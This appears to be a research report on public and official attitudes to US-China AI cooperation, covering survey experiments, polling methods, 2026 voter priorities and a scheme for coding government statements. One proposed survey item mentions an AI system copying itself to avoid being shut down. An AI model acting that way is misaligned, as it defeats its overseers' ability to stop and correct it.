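| India | 3.0* | 1.6* | 5.4 |
| China | 1.3* | 10.5 | −4.0 |
| All seven | 12.5 | 2.9 | 2.9 |

When proposals differed in purpose, Americans chose the safety proposal about 65% of the time and Chinese respondents about 51%. The Chinese preference for safety is tiny but probably real, since it is statistically significant when the researchers leave out the survey weights. Chinese respondents still agreed more strongly than those in the other six countries that AI requires regulation, averaging 5.6 out of 7. They cared most about who writes the rules, and wanted governments to do it.

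Chinese respondents chose national rules over international ones about 53.5% of the time, and Americans had no clear preference. The other five publics preferred international rules. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in the two leading AI powers are less willing to accept international rules because of their countries' competitive position. That would fit the rivalry view, but the experiment had no question about rivalry, and two countries are weak evidence of a pattern.

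The overall preference for international over national rules was 5.0 points for military AI, compared with 2.2 for AI in the workplace and 1.6 for AI in policing. Chinese respondents, however, strongly preferred national rules for warfare, and Americans again showed no significant preference. The two countries that matter most for limiting military AI therefore have the publics least enthusiastic about international rules for it.

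Effects this small also depend on the questionnaire. The preference for international rules was 2.8 points stronger in whichever topic came third than in the one that came first, a difference as large as the overall effect. The preference for safety didn't change significantly with the order.

Lundgren and Tallberg also compared 1,632 "elite" respondents, who had high education, high income and a professional or managerial job, with 6,446 people who had none of these. Safety raised support for a proposal 8.5 points less among the elite group than among the others, and government authority raised it 8.6 points more. The two groups didn't clearly differ on international rules.

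The elite group consists of well-paid professionals, few of whom will influence a treaty. It also has a different mix of countries from the rest of the sample. About 48% of Indian and 35% of Chinese respondents were in the high-income category, compared with about 13% of Americans, Britons and Germans, and respondents in India and China had the weakest preferences for safety. A rough calculation from the income categories suggests that the country mix could produce more than half of the difference between elites and others on safety, even if rich and poor people within each country agreed. Comparing the groups within each country would show how much of the difference remains.

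### What a preference for national rules says about a treaty

The experiment described national rules as "set nationally by each country" and international rules as "agreed internationally by many countries". A deal between the United States and China would fit neither description well, because the two governments would agree on limits and each would then impose them on its own companies through its own laws. A Chinese respondent who likes national rules could support such a deal, and could more easily support an arrangement in which each country matches the other's restraint without a joint written agreement.

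The 53.5% also isn't the share of Chinese people who prefer national rules. Suppose that 7% of respondents always choose the national proposal, and everyone else ignores the level and splits evenly. The national proposal would then win 7% + 93%/2 = 53.5% of the time. A mild preference across most of the population would give the same result. A treaty's opponents would be easy to outnumber in the first case but might be a majority in the second.

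People also judge proposals as a whole. The published estimates imply that a proposal combining safety, government authority and international rules would beat an average alternative in about 54% of comparisons in China and 60% in the United States. Changing "international" to "national" would raise the Chinese figure to about 58%. Chinese respondents therefore like government authority more than they dislike international rules, so a treaty between governments might do better than the table suggests.

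People can also want both levels of regulation. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* reports that majorities in almost all the countries studied supported every form of regulation the researchers asked about. A conjoint experiment shows which level people choose when they must pick one.

The preference could matter most for verification. If Chinese respondents chose national rules to protect sovereignty, many would probably dislike foreign inspectors in Chinese data centres, especially military ones. The official line doesn't explain the preference very well, because President Xi Jinping has publicly called for a global governance framework for AI (MIRI, *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, 2026). A Chinese survey could use the five versions described earlier, from acting alone to suspected cheating. If support stayed steady for matched limits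 but fell when inspectors were added, sovereignty would be the likely obstacle.

### Fear of AI and rivalry in Chinese surveys

The survey of Chinese opinion that deals most directly with AI catastrophe is now old. In April 2024, Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, questioned 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking, China's two most prestigious universities. The students ranked misaligned AI, whose goals conflict with human ones, last among the possible causes of human extinction, behind nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics. 17% agreed that AI could threaten the human race, and 64% disagreed. 35% supported a worldwide six-month pause in developing large AI systems, and 43% opposed it.

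Even so, 61% disagreed that AI "will be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States", and 26% agreed. Corvino and Li interpret this as a belief that cooperation is necessary. But a student who expected AI to be unsafe whatever the two countries did would also have disagreed. It would be better to ask how safe AI development would be with cooperation and how safe it would be without it.

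Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) asked a broader group about uncontrolled AI in July and September 2025. CISS's *Chinese Outlook on International Security* (2025) reports how threatening 2,000 adults considered 17 dangers to China, on a scale from 1 to 5. Some of the results were:

| Danger | Average score | High or very high threat |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic competition with the United States | 3.60 | 60% |
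| Technological blockade and decoupling | 3.28 | 44% |
| AI in nuclear, chemical and biological fields | 3.05 | 34% |
| Uncontrolled general and super AI becoming a reality | 2.86 | 30% |
| Nuclear war | 2.66 | 25% |

Uncontrolled AI ranked thirteenth of the 17 threats in the CISS survey, above nuclear war. The students had ranked nuclear war well above AI, but they were ranking causes of human extinction, while CISS asked about threats to China. CISS respondents may also have given nuclear war a low score because they thought it unlikely. The different rankings therefore don't show that fear of AI grew after 2024.

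The first and fourth rows show that more Chinese adults are worried about the United States than about losing control of AI. They don't show how many worry about both, which could be anywhere from none to all of those worried about losing control. CISS could calculate that number from its data.

A survey by the Carter Center and Emory University suggests that seeing the United States as a threat doesn't rule out cooperation (Zeller, Sexton and Liu, 2026, *Threat and Opportunity*). Of the 2,506 Chinese adults surveyed between October 2025 and January 2026, 73% agreed that the United States threatens China's national security, while 71% saw a common interest in global security and 68% in technological innovation. This means at least 41% saw both a threat and a common interest in innovation. None of the reported questions was about AI, though, and someone who sees a common interest in innovation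 may want American chips rather than joint limits on AI.

Chinese optimism about AI is well documented but hard to interpret. According to Asterisk, an online magazine, more than 85% of Chinese respondents in one international comparison saw AI as more beneficial than harmful, against fewer than 45% of Americans. It argues that optimism and fear can look the same from outside in a population that lived through the mass layoffs of the 1990s. Someone who is afraid of being left behind may take up AI eagerly and praise it to a pollster. A person who expects large benefits may also want limits on the most dangerous systems. Similarly, 80% of the students thought AI would do more good than harm, but 85% wanted the government to regulate it.

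### Who is missing, and what pollsters can ask

All of these surveys recruited people online, as did the nine-country study of military AI. Online samples easily miss older and rural people, who are less likely to use the internet or to join a survey panel. CISS set quotas for urban and rural residents, and the Carter Center for age, gender and region. But a rural quota filled online includes only rural people who use the internet, and they may differ from those who don't.

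Education is a bigger problem in the conjoint experiment. About 46% of its Chinese respondents had at least a bachelor's degree, and only 15% had a lower secondary education or less, compared with more than half of Chinese adults. Weighting can't have fixed this, because no Chinese respondent received a weight above 2.05, which would raise the least educated group's share to 30% at most.

These gaps probably make Chinese opinion look friendlier to the United States than it is. On CISS's five-point scale, people aged 60 and over gave foreign countries an average of 2.28, while those under 45 gave them 2.68. Zeller and colleagues found that only 42% of the wealthiest respondents, a small group, considered the United States a threat, compared with 73% overall. It is unknown whether the missing people are more or less afraid of AI.

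Chinese rules also require foreign researchers to work through a licensed Chinese organisation, and surveys on social subjects need official approval in advance. The Carter Center worked with a Chinese survey company. Researchers may drop questions they expect officials to reject, so the absence of a Chinese poll on stopping AI development, for example, doesn't show that people in China have no view on it. Yawei Liu, a co-author of the Carter Center survey, said in The Star's *Mainland Chinese see Taiwan positively, won’t retreat from US trade war* (2026) that the Chinese public is one "that we actually don't know much about".

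Censorship affects opinions as well as survey questions. Chinese censors have removed online posts about crashes involving self-driving cars, and people who never see bad news about AI have less reason to worry about it. Their optimism is sincere, but it could change quickly if the news did. In an experiment in the CISS survey, news reports changed how people rated the United States. Those who first read negative reports rated it at 35 out of 100, compared with 41 for those who read nothing and 50 for those who read neutral reports. A government with this much influence over the news could probably prepare its public for an AI agreement or turn people against one.

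### Counting opinions that people hide

Some people in China give safe answers to political questions. Corvino and Li point out that the students' support for regulation and for cooperation with the United States matched their government's preferences. The students also gave their WeChat IDs to get paid, so they may have doubted that their answers were anonymous.

A list experiment lets people agree with a sensitive statement without revealing it. Suppose that researchers want to know how many people think the Chinese government is letting AI develop too fast. They randomly divide 2,000 people into two groups. The first group sees three harmless statements:

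- I have used AI to translate a text.
- I would like my child to study engineering.
- I have read a book about AI this month.

One group sees three statements, and the second group sees the same three plus a fourth, "The government is letting AI develop too fast." Everyone reports only how many of the statements they agree with or find true of themselves, so someone who answers "two" doesn't reveal which two.

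If the first group's average is 1.60 and the second group's is 1.95, then

share who agree with the fourth statement = 1.95 − 1.60 = 0.35, or 35%

Random assignment makes the groups alike on the first three statements, so the extra 0.35 must come from the fourth. If only 20% of a separate group agree when asked directly, about 15% of people are probably hiding their view.

This protection is incomplete. A person in the second group who answers "four" reveals that they agree with every statement, including the sensitive one. To make this rare, researchers choose harmless statements so that few people will agree with all of them. Some people may still distrust the procedure and leave the sensitive statement out of their count, and others may count carelessly when the list is longer.

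List experiments also need large samples, because the harmless statements add noise. With 1,000 people in each group and a standard deviation of 0.9 in their counts, the margin of error on the 35% is about 8 points. A direct question to 1,000 people would have a margin of about 2.5 points. Reducing the list experiment's margin to 3 points would take about 6,900 people in each group.

The best-known Chinese results concern support for the Communist Party, which is routinely above 90% when people are asked directly. In *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?*, Carter, Carter and Schick (2024) used list experiments and found support of between 50% and 70%. They consider even these figures an upper limit, because some people may have hidden their opposition in the list experiments too.

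Subtracting 20 or 40 points from every Chinese poll on AI would be a mistake, because some questions are more sensitive than others. Xi himself has warned about losing control of AI, so admitting to that fear carries little risk. Criticising the government's pace, or calling for China to stop while the United States continues, is more sensitive. None of the Chinese AI surveys described here included a list experiment, so how much respondents concealed on these questions is unknown. The conjoint experiment gives respondents some protection, since anyone who picks an international proposal can say that another feature decided it. Neither method can account for opinions that people never formed because censors removed the information.

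### Whether "AI safety" means the same thing

The Chinese word *anquan* covers both "safety" and "security", so a question about AI *anquan* can bring to mind an AI system that nobody can switch off, a leak of personal data or an attack by a foreign power. CISS's survey used the word broadly, giving the capacity to innovate and the number and quality of technology workers as examples of "technological security". A respondent who called that kind of security important would be expressing something close to the rivalry view, but an English-speaking reader could easily mistake the answer for fear of AI.

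Lundgren and Tallberg's phrase, "people's safety against AI harms", avoids much of this by mentioning people and harms. But if Chinese respondents think that innovation also makes people secure, the two purposes will seem less different to them than to Americans, which could partly explain the small preference for safety in China. The phrase also doesn't mention loss of control, and in questions about the workplace it may have made people think of losing their jobs.

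"Transformative AI" is another difficult term. Corvino and Li couldn't translate it literally and used the Chinese for "frontier AI" instead. CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* lists "terminology clarification" among the subjects that American and Chinese experts discuss.

Survey firms often check a translation by having a second translator turn it back into English. This wouldn't reveal that *anquan* also means "security", because "safety" is a correct translation. A better check is to describe specific events and ask people in both countries which are AI safety problems. The events could be an AI system copying itself to avoid being shut down, a chatbot leaking medical records, and a foreign government using AI to cut off electricity. If most Chinese respondents included all three and most Americans only the first, the two countries' answers about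 "AI safety" wouldn't be comparable. Pollsters can avoid the term by asking about AI systems that people can't stop.

### How other countries see the race

Public First, a London consultancy, polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries for a report published in June 2026. Just over a third ranked the development of AI among their top concerns for the next five years, putting it ahead of geopolitical rivalries (GZERO Media, 2026). This is some evidence that people in other countries worry more about AI itself than about which country wins the AI race. But concern about AI development could mean many things, including concern that one's own country is falling behind.

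The poll also asked which country leads in AI. In 11 of the 15 countries, more people named China than the United States. The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* says a "clear majority" named China in each of the 11. China may have been only the most common answer in some of them, since Flanders-China's *China’s AI models lead the global race but lack in trust* reports that at least 40% named it in Canada, Britain and France. Public First did not poll in China.

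Americans' answers show how unstable this measure is. In the Public First poll, according to Futurism, 51% of Americans said the United States was ahead, 24% said China was and 25% didn't know. In Pew's June 2026 survey, three times as many Americans named China as named their own country. About half of Pew's respondents named neither, so some of Public First's 51% may have been people with no firm view who picked the United States. Pollsters should find out how many people really believe China is ahead before testing whether that belief makes people favour racing.

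Pew has also asked people outside the two countries whom they trust to regulate AI. Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025) reports that a median of 53% across 25 countries trusted the European Union, 37% the United States and 27% China. The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026) reports medians for 2026 of 43% for China, 35% for the United States and 34% for the European Union.

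Median trust in China was 16 points higher in 2026 than a year earlier, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the 2026 medians come from only seven middle-income countries. Part of the difference may be real, since a Pew researcher said that views of China had improved in many middle-income countries. Measuring the change would require polling the same countries in both years.

General feelings about AI are also hard to compare. In Pew's 2026 survey of 37 countries, a median of 37% were more worried than excited about AI and 41% were equally worried and excited. In a Gallup poll reported the same month, positive feelings outnumbered negative ones in 34 of 37 countries (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). Both results can be true because many people have both feelings and the pollsters counted them differently. Neither question shows whether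 people want their governments to cooperate on AI.

Trust in a regulator is more relevant to an agreement to limit AI. Across the countries surveyed in 2025, a median of 48% did not trust the United States to regulate AI effectively, and a median of 60% did not trust China to do so. If the two countries made an agreement and checked only each other, many people elsewhere would probably doubt it. Pollsters could ask them whether inspectors from other countries would make it more believable.

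## Checking whether people hold real opinions on AI foreign policy

Few people have had to decide whether inspectors should visit American data centres, or what to do if China broke an AI treaty. Pollsters still get answers to such questions, but some are non-attitudes, meaning answers from people who have no real opinion on the subject. Nobody knows how many, because none of the AI polls described so far asked the same people the same question about China weeks apart. Research on other subjects suggests that answers about a treaty's details will be unstable, while broad attitudes such as distrust of China will be more stable.

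### Guessing, or answering from what comes to mind

The idea of non-attitudes comes from the political scientist Philip Converse, who studied Americans' answers to the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had answered at random. Converse thought that much of this instability came from people who had no opinion but politely picked an answer. On one question, about whether government or private business should provide things like housing and electric power, the results fitted a public in which fewer than 20% of people never changed their view and the rest answered at random.

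Zaller and Feldman (1992) argue instead, in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, that answers are unstable because most people have reasons for both sides of an issue and answer from whichever ones come to mind. Recent news and earlier survey questions make some reasons easier to recall. Someone who fears losing control of AI and also expects China to cheat might support a treaty after reading about a rogue AI agent, then oppose it a month later after reading about Chinese hackers. Both answers would be sincere, even though the person has no settled view of the treaty.

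Zaller and Feldman's *Frame of Reference and the Survey Response* (1987) describes an earlier test of this idea. Interviewers asked 457 Americans what came to mind as they considered three domestic issues, and interviewed 360 people in a second round about a month later. Nearly everyone had something relevant to say, and about two-thirds gave reasons on both sides across the two interviews. This counts against the view that most people have no thoughts on such issues, although the interviews may have prompted some people to think of reasons they had never considered.

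The closest parallel to a question about cooperating with China is from 1980. Interviewers asked the same Americans in January and June whether the country should try hard to get along with Russia. Only about half gave an answer in the same category (cooperate, get tougher, in the middle or unsure) both times, and about 30% would have done so by chance. Yet total support for cooperation only went from 41% to 43%, and support for getting tougher from 33% to 29%, so polls of different people each time would have suggested that the public's views were steady. Still, only 13% switched between cooperating and getting tougher, and most of the other changes were to or from the middle or "unsure".

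Zaller and Feldman also describe a Cold War experiment directly relevant to conditional restraint. When Americans were asked whether the United States should admit communist reporters, 37% said yes. Among those first asked whether Russia should admit American reporters, 73% said yes, because the earlier question had reminded them of reciprocity. Asking first whether China should admit AI inspectors could similarly increase support for letting inspectors into American data centres.

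### Opinions on a law that did not exist

In the best-known test of non-attitudes, George Bishop and his colleagues asked Americans whether they agreed that a fictitious law, the "1975 Public Affairs Act", should be repealed. According to HuffPost's *Beware*, between 20% and 40% of people gave opinions on this and similar invented or obscure laws. In one experiment, offering the answer "haven't thought much about this issue" reduced the share giving an opinion from 24% to 4%. Bishop, Tuchfarber and Oldendick (1986) concluded in *Opinions on Fictitious Issues* that people give such opinions largely because they feel pressure to answer.

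The share of people who give an opinion on an invented law depends on the wording and on how they can decline to answer. In a 2013 online repeat that offered "unsure", 15% gave an opinion. Brookings' *The Obamacare repeal and the illusion of public opinion* reports that 43% did so in 1995, when the question said President Clinton wanted the repeal. In a foreign policy version, HuffPost found that 24% of Americans had a view on repealing an invented "Ukraine Administrative Adjustment Act", with 12% for and 12% against.

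People asked about an unfamiliar issue often try to work out what the question means, so an even split doesn't show that they answered at random. In *Fictitious issues revisited*, Sturgis and Smith (2010) asked people in Britain about two invented bills, and 15% took a side on one and 11% on the other. Labour supporters were more likely than others to back an "Agricultural Trade Bill", perhaps because they thought it was about helping poor countries. People who said they were interested in politics were more likely to give an opinion, especially if they had just said so, while people who knew more about politics were somewhat less likely to. A pollster who first asks how closely people follow AI news may therefore get more made-up opinions.

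An AI survey could ask about an invented agreement between the United States and China, such as a "Lisbon Compute Accord". If 15% of respondents took a side on it, the pollster would have reason to suspect that some answers about real proposals don't reflect real opinions either, but couldn't correct those results by subtracting 15%. Interviewers should explain afterwards that the agreement is fictional, or some respondents may believe it exists.

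### Six checks for a survey on AI and China

The easiest check is to offer "don't know" to a random half of the sample. Suppose support for a treaty is 70% to 30% without that option and 50% to 20% with it. About 30% of people would have no firm view, but supporters would still outnumber opponents by more than two to one. The pollster could report a lead for the treaty, but not that 70% of Americans want one. A third of Americans told Pew they weren't sure which country was ahead in AI, so offering the option could make a large difference. Some people with real views will also choose it, because it takes less effort.

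A pollster could also test people's knowledge by asking whether the United States and China already have a treaty limiting AI, and whether Washington restricts sales of advanced chips to China. Someone who supports a treaty and thinks one already exists may only be endorsing what they take to be current policy. These questions should come after the policy questions, because people who have just failed a quiz may be reluctant to give their opinions. But knowledge doesn't guarantee a settled view. Many of the best-informed people in the Future of Life Institute's survey accepted arguments on both sides.

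Asking how strongly people hold a view shows which side is likely to act. If 60% mildly favour a treaty and 25% are strongly against it, a senator may hear mostly from opponents. Since people can easily claim a strong opinion, it would also help to ask whether they have ever discussed the subject with anyone.

Pollsters can also ask what would change someone's mind. A person who would abandon a treaty if China were caught training a banned system supports it on a clear condition. To distinguish such people from those who are easily swayed, pollsters could tell one random group that China had been caught cheating and another that the treaty would be signed in Geneva. If nearly as many people switch in the second group as in the first, few of those who switched had thought about either the cheating or the location.

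The most direct test is to ask the same people again a few weeks later. This matters most for surveys that sort people by several answers. The pollster identifies conditional restrainers from two answers, one about acting alone and one about matching China. If 80% of people repeat each answer, and the changes are unrelated, only 64% (0.8 × 0.8) will give the same pair both times. A group that looks large in one survey could then have quite different members in the next.

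The last check is an open-ended question about the country's main problems, asked before any mention of AI. It shows how many people bring up AI or China unprompted, but not whether the others have opinions, because someone can firmly oppose an AI treaty and still care more about rent.

### What 70% agreement would mean

Suppose a pollster asks 1,000 people whether they support or oppose an AI treaty with China, asks them again two months later, and finds that 70% give the same answer. If people without opinions answer at random, half of them will repeat their first answer by luck. With s as the share who hold a stable view,

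s + (1 − s) / 2 = 70%, so s = 40%

The other 30 points are people whose two answers matched by chance, and nobody can tell from the answers who they are. The margin of error also doubles, from 2.8 points on the 70% to 5.7 points on the 40%.

The calculation assumes that guessers pick each side equally often and don't remember their first answer. It also assumes that nobody really changes their mind and that people with a view always report it correctly. The table shows how the estimate changes when one of these assumptions fails.

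| What really happens | Share with a stable view |
|---|---|
| All the assumptions hold | 40% |
| Guessers choose "support" 70% of the time | 29% |
| A fifth of guessers remember their first answer and repeat it | 25% |
| 10% of people really change their minds | 50% |
| Everyone has a stable view, but each answer has an 18% chance of not matching it | 100% |

The last row resembles an objection to Converse by the political scientist Christopher Achen, who argued that people's underlying attitudes are very stable and that vague questions make them hard to report. A third interview wouldn't help the pollster choose between the first row and the last, because both predict that 55% of people will give the same answer all three times. Even with a fourth interview, the predictions are only three points apart (47.5% and 44.5%).

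Other evidence is needed to tell whether answers change because the question is unclear or because, as Converse argued, many people have no real opinion. If a clearer question raises agreement from 70% to 85%, the wording was probably the problem. If only people who have thought about AI give stable answers, Converse's explanation fits better. He found some support for it in his own interviews, where people who had brought up an issue themselves gave much steadier answers about it.

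The 1980 question about Russia is a rough guide to how stable opinions on AI foreign policy might be. Among people who took a side in both interviews, about 76% took the same side, which implies that around half of them held a stable view. Relations with Russia had been in the news for decades by then, so opinions on an AI treaty might be less stable.

### How much AI mattered to voters in 2026

Few Americans name AI when pollsters ask what matters most. In autumn 2026, Gallup's *Most Important Problem* recorded 1% for computers and technology and no mentions of the situation with China. Even when Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026) gave voters a list that included AI, only 4% made it their first or second choice. Congressional staff seem to be aware of this, since when Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior staffers which three issues would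 matter most to voters in the midterms, 6% included AI and data centres.

| Poll in 2026 | What it asked | AI | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, autumn | The country's most important problem, in people's own words | 1% | Government, 26%; cost of living, 17% |
| Echelon Insights, June | Biggest or second-biggest issue, from a list | 4% | Cost of living, 46% |
| Pew Research Center, July | The one issue candidates should talk about, in people's own words | Under 4% | Economy, 29%; foreign policy, 4% |
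| Punchbowl News, spring | Congressional staff's view of voters' top three issues | 6% | Rising cost of living, 93% |

Polls around the November midterms gave similar results. Saad (2026), in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, reports that the economy, healthcare and the Iran war were voters' top priorities. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about 4 in 10 voters named the economy as the top issue and 3 in 10 named the state of democracy, so roughly 3 in 10 named anything else.

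Even the small figures for AI probably overstate interest in treaties. Much of the public argument about AI concerns jobs, electricity bills and children's safety, which a government can address through its own laws. Punchbowl's category also combined AI with data centres, which many voters see as a local dispute. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) mentions a poll in which 72% of respondents, some of whom may have no view about China, opposed an AI data centre in their community.

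Some concern about AI also falls under other headings. A person who expects to lose their job to AI may answer "jobs", and one who blames data centres for their electricity bill may answer "cost of living". AI may therefore matter more in elections than the table shows, but mostly as a domestic issue. Worry about Chinese AI could likewise appear under foreign policy, or under national security, which 8% of the voters Echelon polled chose first or second. But there was a war in Iran that year, so many of those answers were probably about something else.

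A follow-up question, "What about AI worries you most?", would separate these concerns. Pollsters should ask everyone, since a sample of 1,000 would include only about 10 people who named AI as the top problem. Even a survey the size of the AP Voter Poll, which reached about 80,000 voters according to PBS News, would include only about 800 at that rate.

### Stable values without detailed opinions

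People may not need detailed knowledge to have a real opinion. Someone who has never heard of AI verification may deeply distrust the Chinese government and oppose any deal with it whenever a pollster asks. That attitude would constrain a president as much as an informed objection.

Converse's own results give this argument some support. Answers about isolationism, a general attitude to the outside world, were more stable than answers about foreign economic or military aid. The most stable policy answers were about school desegregation and fair treatment for Black Americans in jobs and housing, which concerned a group that everyone could picture. China is easier to picture than an inspection regime, so attitudes to China may last longer than opinions on how to inspect data centres. Sturgis and Smith's respondents also seem to have relied on real party loyalties to judge a bill that didn't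 exist.

Differently worded AI polls consistently find a preference for caution, which also suggests that people hold real opinions. But steady totals can hide many people changing their answers, as they did in 1980. A better test would measure caution about new technology and distrust of China in a first interview, then ask the same people about a treaty a month later. If the earlier attitudes predicted the treaty answers even among people who knew little about AI, those people weren't guessing.

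A treaty with China is a hard case for this argument, because caution about AI is a reason to support the treaty and distrust of China is a reason to oppose it. A person could hold both attitudes for years and still change their answer on the treaty from month to month, as Zaller and Feldman would expect. Many Americans may be in this position, since most told Gallup they wanted both AI safety rules and an American lead. Separate questions about caution and distrust are therefore likely to give steadier results than one question about a treaty.

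## Reading what the American and Chinese governments say and agree

Officials have usually thought about AI policy more than voters have, so they are less likely to make up opinions on the spot. But they choose their words for an audience. In September 2026 US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ruled out an AI pause because China wouldn't pause, and in November he called for the two countries to manage shared risks together. A researcher who collected only one of these statements would misjudge his position.

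During 2026 both governments publicly backed human control of AI, set up a dialogue on its risks and agreed to alert each other to serious incidents. Neither agreed to limit AI development. Both seem to accept that they face some common dangers, but President Trump put America's lead ahead of caution when the two conflicted. The public record contains no case in which China's leaders faced a comparable choice.

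### A procedure for coding official texts

Coding means scoring passages by rules that the researcher writes down in advance. For official texts, the researcher should:

1. Collect full texts, since news reports select the most quotable lines. For Chinese texts, this means the Chinese original.
2. Date each text to the day. An official who speaks a week before a summit may be preparing the ground for it.
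3. Record the speaker and the audience, and score each official separately, because members of one government can disagree.
4. Score threat and rivalry separately, and note any restraint on offer (unilateral, conditional, mutual or none).
5. Compare both governments' accounts of the same meeting, and count as agreed only what both confirm.
6. Give more weight to acts that cost a government something than to statements.

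The fourth step needs a scale, such as this one.

| Score | Threat | Rivalry |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No danger from AI, or danger only from the rival's AI | No mention of a contest |
| 1 | Danger from third parties such as criminals, or from no stated source | The countries compete or have conflicting interests |
| 2 | Danger from AI that either country might build or use | Winning, or not falling behind, comes first |

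On each scale, a text gets the score of its highest-scoring passage, because averaging in the polite filler would hide a single important sentence.

Two people should score every passage independently, with the countries' names replaced by "A" and "B" so that their opinions of China don't affect the scores. They will sometimes agree by luck, and a statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

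kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If they agree on 85% of passages and chance alone would produce 58%, kappa is 0.64. A kappa that low suggests the rules need clearer examples.

Translation can also change a score. China's official English readout of the September White House talks, in the Chinese Embassy in Sierra Leone's *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), quotes President Xi Jinping as saying that "AI must be kept under human control". In the state news agency's version, Xinhua's *Xi calls for translating new vision of China-U.S. relationship into action* (2026), he says that the two sides should maintain that control, which, unlike the readout's wording, clearly makes both governments responsible.

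### The record from Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva on May 14, 2024, under President Biden. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes both sides' readouts as positive in tone, but the talks produced no joint statement or project. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to limits on chip exports. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) attributes the lack of progress partly to a mismatch between political and technical delegates.

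In November 2024 Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. In mid-2026 this was still the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. The Geneva talks did not continue after the change of president. Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue* reports that the two governments had agreed to hold a second round. But more than two years passed without one, so an agreement to talk is weak evidence that talks will follow.

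The next table applies the scale to the nuclear statement and to the main texts of 2026.

| Date | Text | Threat | Rivalry |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi on nuclear weapons | 2 | 0 |
| May 2026 | Trump's Fox News interview on the Beijing summit | 1 | 2 |
| May 19 | China's announcement of an AI dialogue | 0 | 0 |
| May 21 | Trump's reason for calling off an AI order | 0 | 2 |
| September | Bessent on why America can't pause | 0 | 2 |
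| September 24 | China's readout of the White House talks (Xi's remarks) | 2 | 1 |
| September 26 | White House announcement of a dialogue and incident channel | 1 | 0 |
| November 10 | Bessent's speech in New York | 2 | 1 |
| November 20 | Bessent's interview on the Shenzhen meeting | 2 | 2 |

In the Fox News interview, Trump said he wanted some guardrails but that they were hard to agree on "when we are competing with each other". Days later, hours before the signing ceremony, he called off an executive order that would have looked like government screening of AI models. *Trump says he’s calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI* (Binkley and O'Brien, 2026) reports that he didn't want anything to "get in the way" of America's lead over China. Two days earlier, Vice President JD Vance had said the administration was trying to balance safety against innovation, so it makes sense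 to score officials separately.

Bessent went further in September. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Taken literally, this rejects only unilateral restraint, and someone who favoured pausing if China did could say the same. But he added that if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters", which is a clear statement of the rivalry view. The reported results of that month's White House meeting did not include an American offer to pause if China did. Such an offer would have tested his claim that the Chinese won't pause.

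Every score of 2 for rivalry in the table comes from an American official's spoken remarks. That doesn't show that Chinese leaders care less about winning, because the Chinese entries are edited texts and Chinese leaders don't give unscripted interviews like those on Fox News. In a fairer comparison, between prepared documents, China's September readout scores higher than the White House announcement on both scales.

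The table omits Xi's July speech in Shanghai because a researcher should score the whole speech, not excerpts. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) quotes Xi on AI's risks and on human control, but the essay argues for cooperation, so Xiao had little reason to quote anything he said about competition. Shanghai hosted a world AI conference that month, at which China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mostly in the Global South (Asia Times, 2026). Promising those countries safe and well-governed AI could help China win partners, whether or not Xi fears losing control of AI.

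### Two accounts of the same meeting

Neither government's readout of the May summit in Beijing mentioned AI, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid*. A few days later, China announced that the leaders had agreed to a dialogue between their governments on AI. The announcement, published as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), refers to developing and governing AI for the good of humanity and doesn't mention any danger. The United States made no matching statement at the time, although Trump and Bessent had both talked about guardrails in interviews. A researcher working in May should have recorded the dialogue as China's announcement with informal American support, not yet as a joint commitment.

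The September record has more disagreements. In China's readout, Trump tells Xi that AI "concerns the future of humanity" and that the two countries should cooperate more on it. In *‘Always under human control’*, Stan (2026) compares this with Trump's post from hours earlier, which said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". Trump had also told the United Nations that week that the United States would reject any global mechanism to control the technology. He may well have said something like this to Xi, since he often adapts to the person he is talking to. But Chinese officials wrote the readout, so it is better evidence of what Beijing wanted from him than of what he believes.

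The two governments also differed over what to call the technology. The White House reported that both leaders had agreed to use Trump's term, "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry said only that it "attaches importance" to his adoption of the term, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026). One government's account can also omit a subject entirely. China's readout covered Taiwan but the White House fact sheet did not, according to Focus Taiwan's *White House fact sheet omits Taiwan in Xi-Trump talks* (2026).

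Both governments confirmed the channel for AI incidents, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports, so it passes the test in step 5. Little in the Chinese record had pointed to it, and the length of a passage there was a poor guide to its importance. When Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York on September 20, the Chinese account in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) had only one short sentence on AI, although the Americans had proposed an alert system in the talks.

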